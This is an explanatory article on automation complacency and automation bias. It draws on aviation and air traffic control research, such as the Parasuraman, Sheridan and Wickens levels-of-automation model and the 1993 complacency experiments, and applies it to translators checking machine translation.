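# Automation complacency and the checking of AI translation

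## What automation complacency and post-editing are

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable but imperfect machine to check it too little, and so miss its failures or notice them late. The idea comes from aviation, where pilots hand much of the flying to an autopilot and remain responsible for what it does. Many translators now do similar work, called post-editing, in which they correct a machine's draft against the original text.

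Suppose a drug company needs the leaflet for a blood thinner translated into Spanish. One English sentence is *Do not take this medicine with aspirin*. The machine's draft, *Tome este medicamento con aspirina*, is correct, idiomatic Spanish, but it leaves out the "not", so a patient who follows it will take the two drugs together. The professional who checks the draft has already approved about two hundred sentences that needed little or no change. She reads this one, finds nothing wrong with the Spanish, and approves it. She could have caught the error only by comparing the draft with the English, which was next to it on her screen.

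### Complacency, bias, trust and reliance

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who worked in human factors (the study of how people and machines work together), defined automation in *Humans and Automation* (1997) as a machine carrying out a function that a person previously performed. Automation often leaves the person in place but changes the job to supervisory monitoring, in which the operator watches the machine and steps in when it doesn't do what it should.

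Parasuraman and Riley also distinguished between the use, misuse and disuse of automation. Use is a person's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when staff silence an alarm because it has gone off falsely too often.

Automation complacency is one form of overreliance. Another is automation bias, people's habit of using a machine's advice instead of looking for information themselves. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996). Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. A translator makes an error of omission if she runs a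 program that looks for missing numbers, gets a clean result and so overlooks a missing paragraph. She makes an error of commission if the program wrongly flags a correct term and she changes it.

The leaflet fits under both headings. The translator checked the machine's output too little, which is complacency, and she accepted a wrong proposal, which looks like a commission error. In a cockpit, it is usually easier to distinguish an autopilot, which someone should be watching, from a device that gives advice. A machine-translated sentence is both finished work and a suggestion, so "overreliance" is often the safer word for what post-editors do.

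In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and although it often accompanies trust, a translator who distrusts a system may still approve its output because the deadline is in an hour, while another who trusts it may compare every line with the source. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show how much translators check.

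### From incident reports to a working definition

In 1976 NASA began to collect confidential incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. The people who coded the reports used complacency as one of their labels for causes. They defined it as a self-satisfaction that may result in a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. The coders had to infer this state of mind from an account written after something had gone wrong.

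Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, asked in the title of a 1981 paper whether the term was useful for air safety at all. He described complacency as a psychological state with a low index of suspicion, and he wanted empirical research to take the place of loose description. Experiments followed in the 1990s. By the time Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), researchers still had no agreed definition, but the two reviewers found a core that many of the definitions shared:

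- A human operator is monitoring an automated system.
- The operator monitors it less than some standard or optimal amount.
- The performance of the whole system observably suffers as a result, usually because the operator misses a malfunction or reacts to it very late.

The working definition treats complacency as a matter of the operator's behavior rather than her state of mind, so an observer can measure it. It also makes complacency harder to prove, because an operator who checks as much as she should will still miss some errors. Proof requires a standard for how much checking was due, and many jobs have none. Post-editing has a rule, at least on paper. According to Nunes Vieira (2019), in *Post-Editing of Machine Translation*, professional settings usually strictly require post-editors to check the machine's output against the source text. The rule does not specify how long or how closely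 they should look.

The best-known example of the pattern happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Within an hour the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. Only a few small letters on the receiver's display showed the change. The autopilot kept steering by these positions, and the officers of the watch kept copying them onto the chart every hour. The officers did not compare them with the positions from a second, independent radio-navigation receiver that was working on the same bridge.

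On the second evening an officer failed to find an expected buoy but told the captain he had seen it. He later explained to investigators that the GPS had shown the ship on its track. About 34 hours after the cable separated, the *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket, some 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. None of the roughly 1,500 people on board was hurt.

All three parts of the definition apply. The officers were supposed to monitor the system, they left out a cross-check that ordinary seamanship demands, and the ship ran aground. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge among the probable causes. It also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system, so "complacency" is at most part of the explanation. The case resembles the leaflet because a means of checking was available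 both times and nobody had a particular reason to use it.

### How people and machines produce a translation

A professional translator usually works in a computer-assisted translation tool, a program that divides the source text into segments, mostly single sentences, and shows each beside a space for its translation. The tool first searches for the same or a similar segment in a translation memory, which stores earlier human translations. If it finds nothing close enough, a machine translation system can fill the space with a draft. The translator edits or replaces the suggested text, confirms the segment and moves to the next.

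In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on post-editing, Nunes Vieira, Alonso and Bywood (2019) trace the practice back to the early 1950s, when researchers wrote of the machine's "human partner" and did not always expect that partner to know the source language. Expert translators were scarce, and an editor who knew only the target language would have been easier to find. Such an editor could not have caught the lost "not". Later comparisons support this. Nunes Vieira reports that people who edit without the source make the text more fluent, but those who have the source preserve its meaning better.

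Translation systems have changed more than the task of post-editing. Statistical systems, the standard until about 2016, assembled a translation from phrases found in large collections of translated text, and the wording was often awkward where the phrases met. A neural machine translation system is a network that learns from such collections to produce a translation piece by piece, basing each piece on the source sentence and the pieces already produced. Its output is much more fluent. Nunes Vieira notes that this fluency may make the remaining errors harder to find, even for an editor who can see the source text, because clumsy wording no longer draws attention to them.

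Large language models, which learn from all kinds of text, can also translate, and users can give them instructions about terminology or tone in ordinary words. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, point out that translation can now happen inside a larger automated process, where the user may not notice it and is even less able to judge it. They also cite evidence that lay users lose more trust over awkward wording than over errors of meaning, which can mislead them more. This finding does not transfer directly to professionals, who have training that lay users lack.

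Clients ask for either light or full post-editing. In light post-editing, the translator aims for a text that is good enough, so she corrects whatever distorts the meaning or makes it hard to understand and leaves clumsy sentences alone. In full post-editing, she aims for the quality of a human translation and also corrects style, grammar, terminology and formatting. The international standard for post-editing, ISO 18587 of 2017, sets requirements only for the full kind. A lost "not" is an error in both kinds, so the translator should catch it even in light post-editing. In practice the two levels are not clearly separated. When Nunes Vieira and a colleague interviewed translators and translation companies, some translators found it hard to keep to one level, and some companies took post-editing to mean lower expectations.

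In static post-editing, the translator edits a finished machine draft. In interactive post-editing, the machine completes her sentence as she types or adapts its next suggestions to her corrections, and she has more control over how much of its output she uses.

After a translator finishes, a second person, called a reviser, may compare the translation with the source. ISO 17100, the general standard for translation services, requires this step but does not cover post-edited machine translation. A company that follows ISO 17100 for its human translations may therefore send out post-edited machine translations that only one person has compared with the source.

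### How much professional work is post-editing

Companies took up post-editing because it is faster than translating from scratch. In a 2014 test at the software company Autodesk, which Nunes Vieira describes, it raised translators' productivity by between 37% (into Polish) and 92% (into French). In an earlier Autodesk test, post-edited texts had fewer errors than texts translated unaided. Post-editing is not necessarily worse than translating from scratch, even when translators rely too much on the machine's draft.

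Industry surveys more often measure the use of machine translation than post-editing itself. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), which had 1,322 respondents, reports that language companies use machine translation in 50% of their projects and freelancers in 54%. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* gives figures from earlier editions of the survey: more than 30% in 2023 and 40% in 2024. The respondents are mainly freelancers and small European companies describing their own work, so these figures are estimates and provide little evidence about the largest firms.

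Translators sometimes consult a machine draft for ideas and then write their own sentences, so not every project that uses machine translation is a post-editing job. But Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* reports that 90 to 98% of respondents who use machine translation or language models do at least some post-editing, though this may be very little.

The most direct count comes from China, where about 40% of companies' translation tasks go through machine translation followed by post-editing, and nearly 30% are completed by technical means alone. The head of a Beijing translation school took these figures from the country's 2026 industry report, and they are quoted in a newspaper report, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?"; 樊, 2026). Complacency requires a human monitor, so the concept does not apply to the tasks completed by technical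 means alone, even if the translations contain errors.

In the European survey, clients supply a machine draft for 24% of freelancers' projects, the same share as the year before. The share of freelancers who use machine translation on their own initiative has risen from 58% to 69%. Many freelancers nevertheless resent the wider move to post-editing, which ELIS Research describes as discounted and less valued than human translation. A lower rate per word gives translators a reason to spend less time on each sentence, regardless of how much they trust the machine.

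For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association of translators at the end of 2025. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work, too, had shifted from translating towards post-editing. In *Competence Framework 2026*, Kocijančič Pokorn, Salmi and colleagues (2026) cite language models and neural machine translation as reasons for revising the reference standard for European master's programmes in translation, which they had last updated in 2022.

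A large part of the profession now checks machine output. Most research on people who check machines concerns cockpits and control rooms, and its findings may not apply to post-editors. A pilot watches a continuous process that nearly always runs well and has to notice the rare occasions when it doesn't. A post-editor gets finished sentences one at a time, alongside the original, and has to act on each segment before moving on, even if she only presses a key to confirm it. She also rewrites many of the drafts, while the officers of the *Royal Majesty* only copied down their GPS positions. These differences might protect her from complacency, or they might matter much less than the long run of sentences that needed no correction.

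## The 2000 model: types of automation, levels and human costs

An autopilot and a translation program are very different machines, so asking whether people neglect both for the same reasons requires a description of automation that fits both. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers one. The researchers wrote it for designers who must decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. Designers often base this decision on what the technology can do or what it would save, but the researchers wanted them to start with how automation affects the people who work with it.

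Thomas Sheridan was an engineer who had studied how people control machines at a distance, and Christopher Wickens was a psychologist who worked on attention in aviation. Much of the model grew out of work on air traffic control. Wickens and Parasuraman had helped edit the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), in which a panel of experts advised on automating the US system. The book includes an earlier form of the model.

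The 2000 definition of automation is slightly broader than Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 definition, because it also covers functions that a person could conceivably carry out. Once a machine has taken over a function completely and permanently, as with a car's starter motor, people tend to stop calling it automation.

### Four functions a machine can take over

Parasuraman and colleagues divided how a person performs a task into four stages: taking in information, making sense of it, deciding what to do and doing it. They conceded that this is a gross simplification, since in real work the stages overlap and feed back into one another. But a machine can perform a counterpart of each stage, which gives four types of automation.

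*Information acquisition* is the sensing and recording of data. At a low level of automation, a machine only moves its sensors, as a civil radar does when it sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern. At a higher level, it also organises the incoming data. For example, air traffic controllers use flight strips, which each carry the details of one flight. An electronic version can sort the strips by which aircraft needs attention first and highlight an aircraft that may have a problem.

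*Information analysis* covers inference and prediction. Some cockpit displays project the future course of a nearby aircraft, and some displays in nuclear power plants show both the present state of the process and where it is heading. A more ambitious system combines several variables into one. When two runways converge, for instance, a display aid can lay the approach path of one aircraft over that of another so that the controller doesn't have to imagine it.

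*Decision and action selection* means choosing among options. Examples include expert systems in medicine and programs that plan a pilot's route around bad weather. Unlike a system that only analyses information, such a system must contain assumptions about how good or bad the possible outcomes would be. A program can predict that two aircraft will come too close without any rule for deciding which should turn. Save (2014), writing in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight*, used the same contrast to argue that helping a controller predict a conflict and finding the best way to resolve it require different kinds of automation.

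*Action implementation* means carrying out the choice, and here the machine replaces a person's hand or voice. A photocopier that sorts, collates and staples automates more of this work than one that leaves the sorting to the user. An air traffic controller who has decided to pass an aircraft to the next sector can do so with a single key press. Designers were also considering systems that would let a pilot load a flight plan sent from the ground with a single key press instead of typing it in.

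A system can have a different level of automation for each of the four types. A radar display with excellent sensors may leave all the analysis, deciding and acting to the controller, while another system does most of the work at every stage.

The National Research Council panel had used only three scales. It combined acquisition and analysis, and it treated action as either manual or automatic. The 2000 paper separated acquisition from analysis and allowed for degrees of action automation. Separating them matters for studying checking, because a person who has the raw data but not the machine's analysis can do more to verify the result than a person who has only the analysis.

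### Ten levels of deciding

The model's best-known part is a scale of ten levels, which Sheridan had developed from work in the 1970s on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The scale applies mainly to decisions.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for a report | Read any report that arrives |
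| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Ask what happened |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learn of the action afterwards |
| 6 | Announces a choice and acts on it after a set time | Veto the choice before the time runs out |
| 5 | Proposes one option and carries it out after approval | Approve or refuse |
| 4 | Proposes one option | Adopt it or choose something else |
| 3 | Offers a short list | Choose from the list |
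| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Choose from the set |
| 1 | Gives no help | Decide and do everything |

Suppose a system detects that two aircraft are on conflicting paths. At level 4, it alerts the controller and suggests a way to separate them, but she can give the pilots a different instruction. At level 6, it might propose the same manoeuvre but would carry it out unless she intervened in time. If she were looking elsewhere, the level 6 system would go ahead as if she had consented, whereas at level 4 nothing would happen.

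Parasuraman and colleagues took their example of level 7 from systems that keep aircraft from flying into the ground. A warning system at level 4 recommends one manoeuvre, which the pilot can ignore. The level 7 system, which engineers had proposed for combat aircraft, would take control if the pilot did not respond. It could arguably be placed at level 6, since a pilot who reacts in time keeps control. Assigning a real system to a level takes judgement, and the National Research Council panel, which printed the same scale, described the levels as qualitative and did not intend them as an ordinal measure.

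The other three types run from low to high without numbered steps. The panel ranked information automation by how many of six features a system has: filtering data, sending each user what is relevant to them, transforming raw figures into something more useful, estimating confidence in its information, comparing its sensors with one another, and processing requests in ordinary language.

### Choosing a type and a level

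The designer first asks what to automate, identifying which of the four types of automation the system would involve, and picks a provisional level for each. She then asks how each choice would affect the people who operate the system. These effects are the primary criteria, and they usually narrow the choice to a range of levels. She then applies secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. If the provisional level fails any of these criteria, she changes it and repeats the evaluation.

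Parasuraman and colleagues gave a hypothetical case in which research shows that people and machine together perform better with level 4 than with no automation, and that performance gets worse above level 6. The designer would then have a lower limit of 4 and an upper limit of 6, and would use the secondary criteria to help choose a level within that range. The procedure depends on such research, which may not exist for a new kind of system.

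Four human effects make up the primary test: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill.

Automation usually aims to reduce workload, and displays that predict or summarise information often reduce it. But a system that is awkward to switch on or needs a lot of data typed in can add to the operator's work, and this extra work tends to come when she is already busy.

Situation awareness is an operator's understanding of what is happening around her and what will happen next. People are less likely to notice changes made by someone or something else than changes they make themselves. If a machine keeps selecting and carrying out decisions, the operator no longer has to weigh the evidence behind each one, and she becomes less aware of the situation. The National Research Council report cites research from 1997 in which automatic updating of flight strips caused a loss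 of awareness that became apparent when the radar failed. The panel concluded that displaying what the automation is doing is necessary but not enough. People seem to remember the state of a system better when they have actively made choices about it.

Loss of skill takes longer. People gradually get worse at the kinds of decisions they no longer make, and they may need the skill most when the machine fails. Parasuraman and colleagues cited a simulation in which people controlled a robotic arm for moving hazardous material. After the automation broke down, those who had worked with an intermediate level of decision automation performed better than those who had worked with higher levels. The panel thought that air traffic controllers who relied on automatic predictions might forget how to project flight paths in their heads but become better at resolving conflicts.

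Reduced awareness, complacency and lost skill together leave an operator "out of the loop" and poorly prepared to take over. The National Research Council panel described the danger by comparing the time a controller needs to restore safe separation after a failure with the time she has before aircraft come too close. Automation can lengthen the time she needs, because she knows less about the traffic and is out of practice. It can also shorten the time she has, because one reason for introducing it is to fit more aircraft into the same airspace. The panel presented its curves of these two times as a plausible hypothesis and called for experiments to measure them.

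### The passage on complacency

The 2000 paper discusses complacency in only a few sentences. Parasuraman and colleagues equated it with excessive trust and wrote that it arises when automation is highly but not perfectly reliable in carrying out decisions. The operator may then fail to monitor the automation and the information it works from. They said complacency is strongest when the operator has several tasks and less apparent when monitoring is her only job. This claim rests largely on an experiment that Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993.

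According to the National Research Council report, people who watch for rare events come to require stronger evidence before they react, so they miss more of the events or notice them later. A more reliable machine fails less often, so its operator is more likely to overlook any given failure. Better automation can still be safer overall if the drop in the number of failures outweighs the operator's greater chance of missing each one.

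Complacency can occur even when a machine makes no decisions and only filters, predicts or combines information, provided it is usually right. The 2000 paper described a study in which pilots searched a simulated scene for ground targets with the help of an automatic cue. When the cue pointed to the wrong place, the pilots detected the target less often. The cue had drawn their attention away from the rest of the display, even though the experimenters had told them it was imperfect.

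Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency might do more harm with decision automation than with information automation, but only one study up to 2000 had directly compared the effects of unreliable automation at different stages, and they asked for more. In that study, which tested decision aids, people gained equally from both kinds as long as the aids were right. When the aids were wrong, a bad recommendation damaged performance much more than bad information about the situation. One explanation is that someone who receives only information still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that something doesn't fit.

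### Reliability and access to the raw data

The first of the secondary criteria is reliability, and designers often have a figure for it, such as 0.997. Parasuraman and colleagues advised caution with such figures, which estimate an average and may have a wide margin of error. Nobody can test a large program against every situation it will meet, either. The National Research Council panel added that analysts cannot foresee every cause of failure, giving the example of a construction worker who cut the power to New York's radar control centre with a digger.

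A machine can also fail while working as designed if the designer's assumptions do not hold. In 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse during a simulated engine failure. The flight software had calculated how to level off based on the conditions when the pilots engaged the level-off mode, and it continued as though both engines were giving full power. The aircraft pitched up steeply, lost speed and went out of control. A failure rate based on component wear would not have predicted the accident.

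Unreliable automation can also lead to disuse. The National Research Council report gives a calculation for an alarm that detects 99.9% of real hazards and goes off falsely on 5.9% of safe occasions. If a hazard is present on one occasion in a thousand, 100,000 occasions will include 100 hazards, and the alarm will catch practically all of them. The other 99,900 occasions will produce about 5,900 false alarms, so only about one alarm in sixty is real. An operator who learns to ignore this alarm is responding sensibly to her experience, but she will sooner or later ignore a real one.

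The harm an error does also depends on whether the operator can still see the original information. Highlighting or sorting information leaves all of it on the screen, while filtering selects certain items to show and may hide the others. An air traffic controller can still find a dangerous aircraft that a program wrongly left unhighlighted, but not one that it removed from the display. The 1998 panel had treated highlighting, with the less relevant items greyed out, as a mild form of filtering. Parasuraman and colleagues separated the two because their consequences differ when the automation is wrong.

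Visible data help only someone who looks at them. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a second set of positions available throughout the voyage. In the targeting study, the wrong cue hid nothing, but the pilots still missed targets. Highlighting lets people recover from the machine's error, but it may also make them less inclined to search the unmarked part of the screen.

### Risk, and the last human action

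The other main secondary criterion is the cost of being wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues defined the risk of a decision as

risk = cost of an error × probability of that error.

An error that causes 100 units of harm and happens once in 1,000 decisions has a risk of 0.1 units per decision. An error that causes a million units of harm and happens once in 100,000 decisions has a risk of 10 units per decision. The second error is a hundred times rarer but carries a hundred times the risk, so a low error rate alone does not justify automating a decision.

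When a person checks a machine's work, the relevant probability is that the machine makes an error and the person misses it. If the machine makes one error in 1,000 decisions and the checker catches half of its errors, one error gets through in every 2,000 decisions. If an improved machine makes one error in 2,000 decisions, but the checker has come to trust it and catches nothing, the same number of errors get through. This is an extreme case, but it shows how complacency could cancel the benefit of a better machine.

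Under the model, a high level of automation suits decisions with little risk, because even a complete failure does little harm and a person who had to approve every trivial decision would have no time for the important ones. High automation can also be right when there is no time for a human response. If certain serious faults occur in a nuclear reactor, the control rods drop into the core automatically, because an operator could not react reliably in time.

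The 2000 paper did not rule out full automation of risky decisions that leave time for thought, as long as nobody expects a person to step in when it fails. If the operator may have to take over, high levels of decision automation put her at risk of complacency and of losing awareness and skill, all of which make taking over difficult. The designer then has to show that the system avoids these problems.

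A designer who automates a risky decision can keep a human step between the decision and its execution. If the operator has to carry out the machine's choice by a deliberate action, she gets a last chance to review it and stop a mistake. Parasuraman and colleagues called this error trapping. The National Research Council panel had recommended the same thing two years earlier: controllers should carry out a computer's suggestion by hand or by voice, because doing so would encourage them to read it. The panel also wanted instructions from the ground to enter the flight computer only when a pilot actively chose to load them.

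But pressing one button is also an active choice. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that a pilot who could accept an instruction with a single key press would be less likely to notice that it was wrong than one who had to type it in. They cited experiments on data link, which sends controllers' instructions to the cockpit as digital messages instead of speech. These experiments support the idea less than one might expect.

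*An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992) is the most informative study. It followed up an earlier experiment in which six transport pilots received 60 faulty clearances (instructions that authorise an aircraft to fly a certain route). In that experiment, the most automated procedure saved time and seemed to let more errors through. But each way of displaying the clearances had its own fixed procedure, so the effects of the automation couldn't be separated from those of the display.

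Hahn and Hansman varied the two separately. Nine airline pilots flew descents in a simulator and received a mix of acceptable clearances and ones they should have refused. Some of the bad ones led into thunderstorms, and others contained routing errors, such as a route to the wrong airport. In some runs the pilots typed the new route into the flight computer, and in others the computer loaded it automatically. The researchers also varied whether the pilots had to read the clearance back to the controller, and whether it arrived as speech, text or a line on the map.

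The pilots caught 96% of the clearances into bad weather, so the procedure could make little difference there. They caught only 55% of the routing errors overall, but 64% with automatic loading and 42% with typing, the opposite of what error trapping would predict. With only 52 routing errors to analyse, the difference was not statistically significant, and typing may have been harder than in a real cockpit because the simulator's keyboard unit differed from the one the pilots knew. The experiment therefore supports neither the claim that automatic loading is safer nor the claim that loading by a single key press makes pilots miss more errors.

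Hahn and Hansman expected pilots to catch more errors the more times they had to review a clearance, but during the experiment they came to think that the kind of review mattered more than the number. A pilot typing waypoint names attends to the spelling and the keys, and may have less attention left for whether the route makes sense. Reading the clearance back seemed to help when loading was automatic and to hinder when pilots typed, though again there were too few data to be sure. If this explanation is right, a manual step catches errors only when it makes the person think about the part that could be wrong, and other kinds of extra effort may even get in the way.

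The 2000 paper also cited work by Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter. In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) included automatic loading among several possible influences on whether pilots notice a conflict between what they want and what the machine proposes. In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) reported that pilots often failed to notice such conflicts and so made poorly informed decisions about the proposals. They did worst when the automation carried out an instruction in an unexpected way, especially when it did more than they expected. Time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automated systems also made detection worse. The finding about low trust does not fit easily with accounts that attribute missed errors to excessive trust in the machine.

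These findings suggest that asking for a person's consent does not ensure that she has checked what she consents to. They do not show how much the problem depends on whether she accepts with one key press or in several steps.

### Recommendations for air traffic control

Parasuraman and colleagues applied the procedure to future air traffic control. They recommended a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided that designers could show the systems were reliable. They also accepted high automation for low-risk decisions, such as handing an aircraft over between sectors, which has easily predicted consequences. For all other decisions, the computer should do no more than suggest a preferred option (level 4).

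The paper's example of a risky situation is a climbing aircraft that might cross the paths of three others. A program may not find the best solution, and the controller would have to deal with the result of a bad choice. If designers still gave the computer more authority over risky decisions, the controller should keep some part in carrying them out so that she could catch an error.

The National Research Council panel had set the same limit for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, and had asked anyone who wanted to exceed it to design safeguards against complacency and the loss of vigilance, skill and teamwork. Its recommendation that controllers act by hand or voice was stricter than the 2000 paper's, because it applied even when the computer only suggested a single option, while the 2000 paper called for a human action only when the computer had more authority.

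The limit at level 4 applies only to this application. Parasuraman and colleagues said that their model does not prescribe what a designer should or should not automate in a particular system, and they offered it as a simple guide, not as a comprehensive set of design principles. Two designers could follow the procedure correctly and arrive at different levels because their systems differ in reliability or in the consequences of an error, or because one has better evidence about how people behave when the machine is wrong. The level can also change while a system is running, rising when the operator is overloaded and falling again when she has time, which is known as adaptive automation.

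## Complacency as a shift of attention: the experimental case

The 2000 model's claim that complacency is strongest when an operator has several tasks comes mainly from two experiments. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented them as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Unlike readers of incident reports, the experimenters could decide when the machine would fail and count the failures that people caught.

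### Three tasks at once

Across the two experiments, 40 people worked at a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants had three tasks, each in its own window. In the first, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In the second, they kept two fuel tanks at a set level by pumping fuel from supply tanks, using pumps that sometimes stopped working. The third had four temperature and pressure gauges, which the automation handled.

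The pointers on the gauges normally wavered a little around the middle of the scale. Now and then a pointer began to waver around a different point, which counted as a malfunction. The automation usually detected the malfunction, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the displaced pointer and press the key for that gauge.

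Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. The experiment had 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, and 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. For half of the participants, the automation's reliability was constant. For some of them it always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%), and for the others it always caught nine (56.25%). For the other half, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Parasuraman and Manzey gave the lower level as 52% in their 2010 review, but nine out of 16 is 56.25%.

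The researchers told all participants to concentrate on the other two tasks because the gauges would be automated. They added that the automation was not completely reliable, so participants had to supervise it and respond to any malfunction it missed.

People detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. Average reliability was about 72% in both groups, so the difference came from whether reliability varied. If these detection rates held at both levels of reliability, person and machine together would have caught about 81% of all malfunctions in the constant condition and 95% in the variable one.

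The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later block. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off, so participants had to find all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant group improved but still did not match the variable group.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this pattern from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work. She had argued that people can form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that routine and repetition reinforce this view. A machine that always behaves the same way would encourage people to decide early how much attention it needs. A machine that alternates between ten minutes of good performance and ten of poor would give them reason to keep checking it.

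Several other explanations do not fit the data. Both groups had detected malfunctions equally well during practice without automation, so neither was better at the task to begin with. They also responded equally fast, which means the variable group did not gain accuracy by taking longer. That group performed no worse on the joystick and fuel tank tasks, so it did not neglect them to watch the gauges.

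Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. Participants with the poorer machine faced seven failures every ten minutes and still missed most of them, which is hard to describe as excessive trust in an excellent machine. The design of the simulation may help explain this, because the computer corrected a malfunction after ten seconds if nobody responded. A participant who had been looking elsewhere would return to a normal gauge and a green light, with no sign that she had missed anything.

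In the other experiment, people monitored only the gauges and detected nearly all of the failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This rules out the idea that the displaced pointers were too hard to see, or that automation makes people inattentive whatever else they are doing. It also fits earlier work on simulated air traffic control, in which people with no other duties noticed failures of a computer aid about as well as they noticed the same problems without one.

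The experiment therefore shows that people can miss many failures they are able to see, partly because of competing tasks. It doesn't show how often they should have looked at the gauges, especially since the experimenters had told them to concentrate elsewhere. Critics later based their main objection on this.

### One failure, and professional operators

Automation that fails between two and seven times in ten minutes is far less reliable than anything an airline would buy. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested a more realistic case, in which the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, only about half of the participants noticed the failure when they also had the other tasks to do. They did better when they monitored the gauges without automation or had nothing else to do. They were also more likely to miss a failure near the end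 of the session than near the beginning.

Using a single failure per participant rules out one possible explanation of the 1993 result, that people notice some failures and tire of responding to them. It also makes measurement less precise, because each participant provides only one hit or miss. Researchers can compare how many people caught the failure but can't estimate how well any one person monitors.

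Most of these participants were students or other volunteers, but the pilots in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed showed the same effect. In one study, pilots qualified to fly on instruments detected fewer engine faults with an automated alerting system than when they monitored the engine themselves.

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports a similar result for experienced air traffic controllers. They worked with a simulation of "free flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots would choose more of their own routes. A decision aid pointed out pairs of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a further experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

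### Looking away, and looking without seeing

Detection rates don't show why people missed a problem. People may not have looked, or they may have looked without taking in what was there. They may even have noticed the problem but trusted the machine's output over their own judgment.

Metzger and Parasuraman recorded where the controllers looked. According to the 2010 review, those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it. The aircraft were visible on the radar the whole time. This is the most direct evidence that complacency involves moving attention away from the raw data, but because the controllers chose where to look, it does not establish that looking less often caused the misses. Some controllers may have been struggling with the traffic and had less time both to look and to think.

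In 1997, Duley and colleagues placed the automated system's gauges on top of the tracking display, so that anyone following the target with the joystick had them in view. People still missed automation failures, although this layout should have solved the problem if its only cause were that people look elsewhere. Someone can have a gauge in view without reading its pointer, but the result makes it hard to blame the misses on the distance between the two displays.

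Parasuraman and Manzey compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something plainly visible because they are attending to something else. They found a similar pattern in experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Some people called up all the readings they needed to see that an automatic diagnosis was wrong, then followed it anyway. An observer who only counted checks would have considered these people careful.

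### What changes the effect

Later studies qualify the finding that the level of reliability makes no difference. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots and found that high, constant reliability increased complacency. In other experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, which compared machines that were nearly always right, people were worse at detecting failures of the more reliable ones. The 1993 experiment was poorly suited to finding an effect of reliability because it had few participants at each level and compared two machines that failed often.

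The constancy of automation seems to affect monitoring in its own right. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether people monitor better if the system sometimes returns the automated task to them. The handover improved their later monitoring of the automation, whether it followed a fixed model or depended on the person's performance. Manual work, like a change in reliability, interrupts a long period in which nothing prompts people to check the automation.

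Workload has the most consistent influence on complacency, which nearly disappears when people have only one task. The experiments mostly compared one task with several, so they do not show that each additional task makes monitoring worse by a fixed amount. The other tasks also demanded constant attention, because leaving a joystick alone for a few seconds produces an immediately visible error, while neglecting a gauge usually has no consequence.

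People are especially likely to miss the first failure after a long period of correct operation. Once they have noticed one, they tend to watch more closely, as the constant group did when its automation stopped working altogether. A checker who has never found an error in the machine's translations may therefore check less closely than someone who found one this morning, even if they use the same machine.

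Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs in both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Someone who practises with a reliable machine gets better at the manual tasks but gains little experience of the machine's failures. Professional knowledge may help her recognise a failure when she checks the machine's output, but it doesn't ensure that she will check.

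### When the machine gives advice

In the gauge experiments, the automation gave no signal when it failed. An automated adviser can also fail by recommending the wrong action, and Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues designed experiments that measured both kinds of failure.

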